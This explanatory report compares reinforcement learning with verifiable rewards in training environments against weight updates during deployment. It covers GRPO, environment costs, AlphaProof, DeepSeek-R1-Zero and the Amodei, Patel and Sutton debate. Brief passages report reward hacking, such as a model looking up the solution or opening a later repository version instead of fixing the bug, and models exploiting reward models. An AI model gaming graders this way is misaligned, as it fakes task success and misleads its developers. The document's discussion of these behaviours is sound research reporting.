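# Outcome-based reinforcement learning in training environments versus learning during deployment

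## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models are programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software. The companies that build them now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score for the result, and is trained to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Almost all of this training happens before release. After release, the model works for large numbers of people but usually does not change. Researchers disagree about whether training before release is enough to produce a broadly competent system, or whether a model must also learn from the work it does after release.

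Before releasing a model, a developer can make ten thousand copies of a software repository (the folder that holds a program's code and its history), each containing the same bug, and have the model try to repair every copy. Automatic tests check each repair, and training shifts the model towards the ones that passed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the same practice with a thousand agents working in parallel, each on an identical copy. After release, a customer might ask the model to fix a similar bug, and the fix might break the customer's build, the process that turns source code into a working program. The customer's team would lose a day, but the model would not change, so another customer with the same problem could get the same bad fix.

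### From training to release

A language model is a neural network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and arithmetic that uses them to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little until the network behaves usefully. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

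The first stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict human text. The network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that the writer actually used more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text in that model's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens. A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but is not yet a good assistant, so the later stages, together called post-training, work on how the model behaves.

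One part of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses human preferences. People read two answers the model wrote to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers still use human choices to train current models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

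Another part replaces human judgement with a check that a program can carry out. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented set of models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but uses a verifier in place of the reward model. The verifier is a program or rule that gives a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. It may compare a mathematical result with the known answer, run a test suite or call a proof checker. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of the field, credits RLVR with removing both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them.

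Most reinforcement learning terms carry over to text. The model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, describes the usual mapping, in which each token is an action and the text so far, with that token appended, becomes the next situation. An attempt (papers say "rollout" or "trajectory") is one complete try at a task, including all the model's actions and everything it observed. In RLVR, attempts normally come from the same version of the model that is being trained, which makes them on-policy data, and the algorithm raises the probability of the actions in attempts that did well.

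A mathematics problem needs little more than a question and an answer, but fixing software or booking a flat also requires somewhere to act. A training environment is a closed setting for this that developers can reset to its starting state as often as they like. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around this industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe it as the actions available to the model plus the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of their examples, the environment is a repository at a point in its history when some tests fail, and the grader reruns the tests. In another, it is a copy of Airbnb's website, and the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. Environments have become a sizeable business. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed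 spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Earlier, the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 had used roughly 10,000 prompts.

The grader in such a setting usually gives an outcome reward, which scores the result of the whole attempt rather than each step. An agent may take hundreds of steps before the tests run, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which of them caused the result. Because an outcome reward depends only on satisfying the grader, an agent can also get a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. A researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain gave the example of a model that looks up the solution or opens a later version of the repository instead of fixing the bug.

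In practice, training is less orderly than this sequence. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and notes that some developers train several specialised models and then merge their weights. Environments are also useful outside reinforcement learning, because a model can learn by imitating successful attempts.

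Developers then test the model, which only makes sense if customers get the same model that was tested. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of Claude Opus 5 during training, but its published results describe the final one unless it specifies otherwise. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) from earlier rounds and ran automated attackers to look for new ones.

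For that reason, among others, the weights stay fixed during deployment, the period when a released model does work for real users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Anthropic tells customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights of an existing model ID, and that a changed version gets a new ID. The software around the weights can still change, including the safety classifiers and the component that routes requests, so customers may notice small differences in behaviour.

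User data does reach later models. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, but did use data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, subject to users' privacy settings. The latest collection date it gives is 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release. So the broken build from the opening example might be included in a successor's training data, if the customer's settings allow it. The successor would then train on a record of another model's mistake, while the original model would continue to make it.

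### Weights and context

A model with fixed weights can still adapt, because its behaviour also depends on its context, the text it is currently given, such as instructions, conversation, files and error messages. If the customer pastes in the log of the failed build, the model may well find its mistake and write a better fix. Adapting within a session in this way, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls "learning" a misnomer here if the word implies a permanent update of the system. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, could hold roughly 2 million tokens of context, about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate.

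Despite the name, products with a "memory" don't change the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, Claude calls the tool to write a note, the customer's own application saves it as a file outside the model, and in a later session Claude reads the file back into its context before starting work. One sample note records that a client, Acme Corp, prefers follow-ups by email. Deleting the file removes the preference, because it was never in the weights. Searching a document store also adds information to the context without changing the weights, as does compaction, in which a model writes a summary when its context fills up. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, treats memory files and compaction as functionally the same: compressed information that the model passes to a future instance.

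Adapting through the context is quick and takes little compute, but *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, argues that it cannot typically match the gains from changing the weights. Changing the weights, however, risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on something new. The same weights store everything the network can do, so adjusting them for one purpose disturbs its other abilities.

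Lessons stored as text outside the weights can also be lost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) put a small open model through three unrelated subjects in turn. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised performance on financial questions by almost 40% while the model was working on them, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology.

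Continual learning is learning that goes on throughout a system's working life instead of ending before release. The same paper counts edited instructions and external notes as continual learning, while Patel uses the term only for changes to the weights. This report uses "deployment learning" for the narrower idea of changing a model's weights based on what happened while it was deployed. The Oxford group gives the example of an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. A few narrow products already work roughly like this, including the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor. For general assistants, researchers are looking for ways to transfer what a model learned in its context into its weights. A prominent candidate is on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs to behave as it would if the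 useful experience were still in its context.

### Four conditions

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a compact account of experience in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*: "You do things, you see what happens, and that's what you learn from." Sutton added that a learner has to adjust when something unexpected happens, and that learning continually means learning during normal interaction with the world. Taken together, these remarks contain four separate conditions:

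1. The actions are the model's own, not a record of what somebody else did.
2. The result comes from something other than a human's opinion of the action.
3. The result changes the model lastingly.
4. The process continues while the model does real work.

The methods described so far meet different combinations of them.

| Method | Own actions | Result other than human opinion | Lasting change | During real work |
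|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | No | No | Yes | No |
| Training on human preferences | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| RLVR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| In-context learning | Yes | Often | No | Yes |
| Deployment learning | Yes | Depends on the signal | Yes | Yes |

Text prediction is marked "No" in both of the first two columns because the model's guess has no effect on what comes next. As Sutton says of tokens, "if you predict them, you don't influence them." The guess looks a little like an action, and it gets corrected, but the passage continues as its author wrote it.

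The "Yes" for RLVR in the second column is most clearly correct when the verifier is a test suite or a proof checker. People wrote the tests, but they did not judge each attempt by whether they liked it. Barber and Denain report that some graders are language models applying a written rubric, and their scores are closer to opinions, though not human ones.

Deployment learning can fail the same condition. A failed build is a result in the required sense, but Patel imagines a user who gives the model a thumbs up or thumbs down after a week of joint work, and this verdict decides whether the week's lessons go into the weights. The model would then be learning on the job from a human's opinion. In-context learning has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale, because the context may contain an error message or only a complaint.

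Together, RLVR and in-context learning cover all four columns, but no single event covers them all. Training on the practice repository changed the model's weights, but it was not real work. When the model did real work on the customer's build, whatever it gathered from the error log disappeared with the session or went into a file. There are three main views on how much this gap matters.

Patel describes the large AI companies as betting that training environments are enough. They expect practice on millions of checkable tasks to produce a model that adapts so well within a session that its weights need not change after release. Sutton holds that learning has to continue in the world, with an intelligent agent learning from its own experience for as long as it operates and no special training phase. That is also the aim of Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Khurram Javed, according to Sequoia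 Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Patel himself thinks that RLVR in training environments will first make a model competent enough to send out to work, and that the work will then become the main way it improves.

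## The view that training on checked outcomes is already learning from consequences

The companies' bet is based on the claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is already a way of learning from consequences. If a model tries to repair a program, the tests fail, and training then makes that kind of repair less likely, the model has learned from the consequences of its action, even though the program was only a practice copy. One can accept this and still doubt that such training is enough.

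### How scores change the weights

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network alongside the model to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out, then compares the actual result with that estimate. The second network is typically about as large as the model itself, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to make accurate, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO replaces the network's estimate with the average score from several attempts by the model at the same task.

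The verifier gives each attempt in the group a reward, r. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, A, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix the bug in the practice repository, and two of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two passing attempts more probable and the tokens in the other six less probable.

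Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces fifty opening steps spent on a wrong theory of the bug if the attempt eventually passes, and discourages a correct diagnosis if the attempt fails because of a later typing mistake. The method relies on many groups of attempts to correct this, since a good diagnosis appears more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and training favours it on balance. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, which assigns credit more precisely but requires a model that can judge unfinished work.

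Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results extra weight. A single pass among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. When 70% of the attempts pass, each pass gets about +0.65 and each failure about −1.53. If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't favor any attempt over another. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on extending reasoning skills from mathematics to other subjects, discards such groups of attempts.

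The advantages go into the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase:

J = average of [ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − βD ]

The average runs over the tokens in each attempt, the attempts in each group, and the tasks. For each token, ρ is the model's current probability for that token divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The two probabilities are equal at first, so ρ starts at 1. Training can increase the objective by making a token more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative.

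The clip function limits how far one batch of attempts can push the model. It treats any ratio above 1 + ε as 1 + ε, and any ratio below 1 − ε as 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, a token from a passing attempt contributes 1.73 at the start and about 1.90 once its ratio reaches 1.1. Its contribution is capped at 1.2 × 1.73, about 2.08, so raising its ratio past 1.2 gains nothing. For a token from a failing attempt, lowering the ratio below 0.8 gains nothing. Because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, the limit applies only when the ratio moves in the direction that improves the objective. If an update accidentally makes a token from a failing attempt more probable, the full penalty still applies and pushes its probability back down.

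The limit matters because the weights can change between when the model makes an attempt and when it is trained on that attempt. For DeepSeekMath, the developers updated the model once per batch, so the attempts always came from the current weights. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the later model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers collected 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 portions, with an update for each. By the last portion, the weights had changed fifteen times since the model made those attempts. So the data in RLVR are often only approximately on-policy. Developers have to judge how tightly to clip. In one stage of training the related model DeepSeek-R1, the same team set ε to 10, which let a token's ratio rise to 11 before the limit applied. They warn that a low value cuts off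 learning for many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable.

The last term, βD, penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' token probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers have since weakened the penalty. β was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and the R1-Zero team also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with software tools, omit the penalty. Weakening the penalty gives the rewards more influence on the model's behaviour relative to the text it first learned to imitate.

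GRPO works with rewards from any source. In *DeepSeekMath*, they came from a reward model. The model being trained made 64 attempts at each of roughly 144,000 questions, and its accuracy on a benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Guo and colleagues kept GRPO but replaced the reward model with fixed rules that check the answer, partly because they had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training. The claim that this kind of training is learning from consequences depends on that replacement, because a reward model's score is hardly a consequence.

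### What the model practises on, and what it costs

The interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026 describe the industry that supplies training environments. Besides code repositories, suppliers sell imitations of office software. In a copy of Excel, the model might have to turn raw data into a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. In a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, it might have to find five-year growth rates for a list of companies. Suppliers often deliver an environment as a Docker container, which packages software with everything it needs to run.

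A coding environment often contains just one task, because preparing a repository is fairly cheap. An imitation application costs more to build but can support hundreds of tasks. The people whom Barber and Denain interviewed, and the industry estimates they cite, give these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
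| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights to an environment or task raise its price four- or fivefold. Even so, the computing used to train on a task usually costs more than the task itself, so buying cheap tasks is a poor way to save money. A $200 task with a faulty grader can waste twelve times its price in computing. Computing is also the larger expense in companies' total spending. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research and development computing at around $19 billion, far more than any reported budget for environments.

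Buyers also care about difficulty because, under the advantage formula, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and the computing power spent on them is wasted. Several interviewees wanted the current model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance that every attempt fails is 72% for a group of 16 and about 8% for a group of 128. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may start to pass the hardest ones after training on the others. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, developers may drop it and move on to harder ones.

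A pass rate of zero can also mean that the task is impossible. To rule this out, a supplier can ask a second person to solve the task without seeing the answer. Checks like these are hard to keep up as volume grows, and one founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". A researcher at an AI company complained that many copies of websites are hastily generated with AI and too buggy to be useful.

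The first training tasks were in mathematics and coding, and at the time of the interviews the fastest growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Some tasks come from real use. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor can build training tasks from its own users' data. A failure at a customer's site could therefore become a training task for a later model, which could attempt a reconstruction of the problem a hundred times and have each attempt graded.

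### The model's own attempts and an independent check

The clearest case of a result that doesn't depend on human opinion comes from mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language with a built-in proof checker. At each step, AlphaProof receives what it has established so far and what remains to be proved, and it responds with a tactic, a short command that transforms the problem. Lean runs the command and returns the new situation. An attempt ends when Lean accepts the whole proof or time runs out. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so it scores best by finding short proofs.

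AlphaProof began by imitating people. Its developers first trained its 3-billion-weight network to predict code and mathematical text. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples, each pairing a situation in a human-written Lean proof with the tactic the human chose. After that, it learned from its own attempts. This required far more formal problems than people had written, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations were inexact, but this did little harm because even a mistranslated problem is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean can check either result without an answer key.

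David Silver, who also worked on AlphaProof, and Sutton count whole proofs in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that AlphaProof first saw around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker, or about a thousand for every human one. Hubert and colleagues count single steps and problem statements, but their figures support the same conclusion. People supplied the problems that the language model translated, while the system's own search produced nearly all of the proofs.

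At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the score of a silver medallist, although it needed days of computing. AlphaProof combined a specialised network with a tree search that explores many continuations of a proof, so it was not a general assistant. Still, it shows that a system can get well past its human examples when a checker evaluates its actions and the results are used to update its weights.

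DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the same period, applied the idea to a general language model. Guo and colleagues started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. They rewarded the model for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. To check results, a rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler ran programs against test cases. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

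During that training, its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's score. Its attempts also grew much longer, as it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in these passages. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than human annotation. They also describe the training as unlocking potential that the pretrained model already had, and researchers still dispute how much ability RLVR adds.

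Defenders of the view say these examples meet the conditions that matter: the model produced the attempts itself, a proof checker or compiler tested whether they worked, and the model's weights changed afterwards. Silver and Sutton partly agree. They distinguish grounded rewards, which come from an action's effect, from rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates the action without waiting to see its effect. Lean's acceptance of a proof is clearly a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work as signs that a shift from human data to experience may already have begun.

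R1-Zero also showed how narrow the results of this training can be. Its output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-reasoning. On a test of following instructions it scored 46.6%, against 83.3% for the finished DeepSeek-R1, whose training added supervised examples and rewards based on preferences. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and it reported no large improvement there. The environments that companies were buying a year later, with whole repositories and imitation office software, are meant to fill this gap.

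Silver and Sutton's definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm also helps the defenders. In a footnote, they include any algorithm that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and they allow it to adapt "by any means", such as updating the weights of a neural network or adapting in context to feedback from the environment. Under this definition, the model that reads the log of a customer's failed build and then writes a better fix is doing reinforcement learning during deployment, even though its weights are fixed. Sutton seems to demand more in his remarks to Patel, where the learner itself has to change. Silver and Sutton also want more than this in their essay, where they complain that little or no information carries over from one episode to the next in current systems. The definition therefore lets defenders call what the model does "learning", but it doesn't establish how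 much of a job a model can learn in a single session.

### Why a released model might not need new weights

The stronger claim is that training before release, together with in-context learning afterwards, will be enough. Patel doubts this but states the case for it fairly. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as efficient as humans at learning from each example during training. Defenders answer that this hardly matters, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Customers notice only how capable the model is and how fast it learns within their own session. Both have been improving as companies do more reinforcement learning.

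At the prices above, a million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, plus $2,400 of computing per task, would cost roughly $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion. Spread over ten billion sessions, that is 26 to 44 cents per session. This estimate leaves out pretraining and the environments themselves, but it shows why a company might accept very inefficient training. A model might need a thousand attempts to learn how to file an expense report, far more than an employer would tolerate from a person, but it can make those attempts once and every customer benefits.

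As AlphaProof trained, it needed less and less search to solve the same share of new problems. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of simulated search per problem, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. Training took about 80,000 chip-days, or 20 days on 4,000 AI chips, but it reduced the computation needed for each later proof.

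The same system also provides evidence that fixed weights have limits. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem by searching, it was allowed to train further at the time of use. It generated variations on the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and updated its weights by practising on them. On two benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved by about 15 percentage points over a 12-hour search on one chip. The comparison is uneven, since the extra training could take hundreds of chip-days per problem, and tree search is different from in-context learning. The new experience also came from more practice with a checker, so a defender of training environments could reasonably claim the result as well.

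Spreading the cost also works only for lessons that many customers can use, such as how to fix a common type of bug. No developer will pay for a training run to teach a model the odd way one company builds its software, so on this view the model has to learn that from the context. The argument therefore depends on how much a model can learn in a session.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended this position repeatedly. When asked about the lack of continual learning in a Big Technology Podcast interview that premiered on 30 July 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he described a hypothetical Nobel laureate in biology who can't absorb any new information. He said ten million such people would still make many breakthroughs, though there would be things they couldn't do. Models are better off, he added, because they take in information during a session. He saw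 no reason in principle why a context could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and called this a question of supporting such contexts when the model runs.

The thought experiment supports a claim about economic and scientific impact, but it gives little reason to think that a model with fixed weights could do everything an experienced employee can. Amodei did not say that it could. Other defenders also differ in how much they claim. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that language models would transform the world even if they stayed at their current level and never learned continually. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a book on RLHF, goes further and expects that developers who simply keep scaling will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

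In February 2026 Amodei gave a fuller account to Patel, in *Dario Amodei*. He placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between human evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. Evolution gave people brains with a good deal of structure, while a network starts from random numbers, so it is no surprise that the network needs far more data. In-context learning then resembles learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". Amodei pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning a very large number of AI systems at the level of the best human experts. He was not certain and allowed that there might be gaps, but he was more confident that existing methods would get a large part of the way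 there.

Patel asked why companies are spending so much to teach models Slack and web browsers in advance if models are about to learn on the job from their context. Amodei answered with the history of pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things that nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, which amounts to a rough statistical regression. On this account, a copy of Slack adds variety to the training, as one more website did for GPT-2, and the skill of using Slack is incidental. What suppliers told Barber and Denain only partly fits this account. One founder said that the large developers concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to measure, which sounds more like training for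 particular jobs. Experiments are needed to determine how far skills carry over from one environment to another.

Even if the training generalises, companies may have to pay for it more than once. Amodei said that scores on many reinforcement learning tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If doubling the training adds five points, the next five points require doubling it again. Companies also release new models often and have to pay for more training each time. This spending makes sense as long as the number of users, or what they are willing to pay, grows fast enough to cover it.

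Amodei's best evidence that context can replace experience on the job came from programming. A new engineer may need six months to learn a large codebase, while a model reads it at the start of a session. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and mentioned engineers at Anthropic who no longer write any code. These are the impressions of someone whose company sells the product, but if the inability to learn on the job were the main obstacle in programming, customers would probably complain more about the model's unfamiliarity with their code.

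Patel replied that programming is a special case because a codebase is a written record of most of what an engineer needs to know, and few other jobs have one. As an example, Patel described the podcast's video editors, who learn over several months what the audience likes and which trade-offs Patel prefers. Models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking good clips from a transcript, but Patel could not help them improve over time, as one would with an employee. Amodei answered that a model that could use a computer well could reconstruct this knowledge by watching the old interviews, going through the history of edits, reading what viewers wrote, and questioning Patel and the staff. Amodei guessed that there was about an even chance that, within one to three years, an AI would match an editor with six months' experience.

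The two positions are closer than they sound, because both sides accept that a model can learn from its context when the knowledge is in a form it can read. They disagree about how much of the knowledge a job requires is already in that form, or could be if a model asked the right questions. An editor probably learns some things only by making a cut, hearing that it was wrong and trying again. A model can also do this within a session if the session lasts long enough.

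That makes context length important. If a million tokens corresponds to a week of a person's reading, six months would take about 26 million. Patel pointed out that context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, while users reported that models became less reliable as the context filled up. Amodei considered this an engineering problem. A model may do badly with long contexts because its developers trained it on shorter ones, and training on longer ones can fix that. Serving long contexts to customers also takes a great deal of memory, a problem Amodei expected engineers to solve.

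Anthropic has not relied on this argument alone. Amodei told Patel that the company was also working on continual learning, meaning a single model that learns on the job, and saw a good chance of success within a year or two. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had gone further, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. As of December 2026, the weights of Anthropic's released models are still fixed.

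## The view that learning has to continue in the world

Richard Sutton would object to fixed weights even if a model could take in a hundred million words per session, because his objection is about what it means to know something. He explained it at length in the September 2025 interview with Patel.

### Goals, predictions and surprise

Sutton starts from goals. He likes a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A goal makes some actions right and others wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can try an action and find out whether it was right. Pretraining offers no such standard, so when a pretrained model answers a customer's question, nothing in its training defines whether the answer is good.

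Sutton likewise thinks of knowledge as a learner's predictions about its own stream of experience, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action. Later experience confirms or refutes these predictions. For example, an engineer who believes that renaming a file will break the build can test this by renaming it. Sutton calls this kind of check "ground truth". He holds that language models lack it because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

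Patel objected that a model, when asked, will predict how a user will respond. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well but denied that it had a prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing in it changes if the user responds differently. Sutton's point matters most for released models. Similarly, a weather program that never changed its forecasting rule, however often it rained on days it had forecast to be dry, would not be learning from the weather, even if its forecasts were usually good.

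Much of this argument applies to pretraining but not to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The tests in the practice repository give the model a goal, and until the model is released, training changes it when it fails them. Sutton could still object that GRPO only teaches the model which actions to take and doesn't teach it to predict their effects.

A later argument of Sutton's has the same limit. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argues that ordinary generative AI cannot tell which of its new ideas are good because it cannot evaluate its own results. A proof checker or a test suite, though, provides that evaluation.

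It is harder to say whether a released model can be surprised within a session. Patel pointed to models that notice halfway through a mathematics problem that their approach is wrong, and start again. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now co-founder, addressed this kind of case in their 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. He said that new text changes the model's state but not the way it has learned to respond to that state.

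Javed compared this with people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where the body is. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain had relied on proprioception for twenty years, and it replaced the skills that depended on it once it was gone. A model with fixed weights could read a note about such a change, but it could respond only with skills it already had.

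Sutton's claim that language models have no model of the world is more doubtful. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide range of goals, its policy can be used to estimate the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. The more competent the agent, the more accurate the estimates. A competent enough language model must therefore contain information about consequences, wherever that information came from. But the paper stresses, as does the blogger kosti, that being able to extract the probabilities doesn't prove that the agent uses them. The result also doesn't address Sutton's point about surprise, since a language model could have an accurate model of the world at release and not update it when the world changed.

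### Mathematics, compilers and the empirical world

Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they evidently had the goal of solving the problems, and that developers could presumably extend this to other fields. Sutton accepted that the models had a goal in some sense, but replied that "the math problems are different." In his view, finding a proof is like planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned.

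He gave the reason more fully to Sequoia Capital. In Go, the programmers know how each move changes the board. In mathematics, Lean computes how each step changes the state of the proof, so AlphaProof never had to discover what a step does. No program can compute how a client will react to a late invoice, so an agent working in an office would have to learn this before it could plan.

Sutton then said, too strongly, that the field had no example of a system that learns such a model and plans with it. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and planned with it, and Silver and Sutton cite the work in their essay. Javed immediately offered a narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself. People use such abstractions when they plan a trip in terms of flights and hotels instead of muscle movements, and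 nobody gives them a complete list in advance.

Running code resembles both mathematics and action in the world. A compiler applies fixed rules, so a person could in principle work out whether a program compiles from the definition of the language, just as they could check a proof. The same is true of whether a program passes a test suite in a sealed container. In this sense coding environments belong with mathematics, which probably explains much of the success of training in them. Developers can copy the software exactly, so what a model learns about the copy is also true of the original.

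The customer's broken build from earlier is different because it may depend on an old library on one server, or on a colleague who changes the settings by hand every Friday. Neither appears in the practice repository or in any specification. Whether a fix passes the tests is a mathematical question in Sutton's sense, but whether it helps the customer is an empirical one. A model trained only to pass tests can become very good at that and still be wrong about what will help the customer.

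### The big world hypothesis

If developers could copy the customer's whole situation into training, a model could learn everything beforehand and Sutton's objection would matter little in practice. Javed and Sutton think this will never happen because the world is far more complex than any agent in it. They call this the big world hypothesis and set it out in a 2024 paper of that name. One argument for it is that the world contains other agents. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the two largest AI systems in existence could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other.

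Every agent therefore has to approximate, and Sutton expects the approximations to be very rough. The best an agent can do is fit its approximation to the part of the world it is in, and refit it when the agent moves to another part.

Suppose, for example, that a program can store only one number and has to predict delivery times, which are 20 minutes in one town and 40 in another. If the developers train it on both towns and then freeze it, a sensible compromise is 30, which is wrong by ten minutes in both towns. If the program keeps adjusting, it settles near 20 in the first town and drifts to 40 after moving to the second. It then no longer has an estimate for the first town, but this causes no errors until it goes back.

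Defenders of fixed weights can fairly reply that the frozen program makes no errors if it has two numbers and can read the town's name from its context. Large models have room for a great many towns. Sutton's answer is, in effect, that there will always be more towns than a model has numbers for. He told Patel that people become useful at work by encountering their own particular part of the world, including what their colleagues like, "as opposed to what average people like." Nobody could have trained all of that into a model before deployment.

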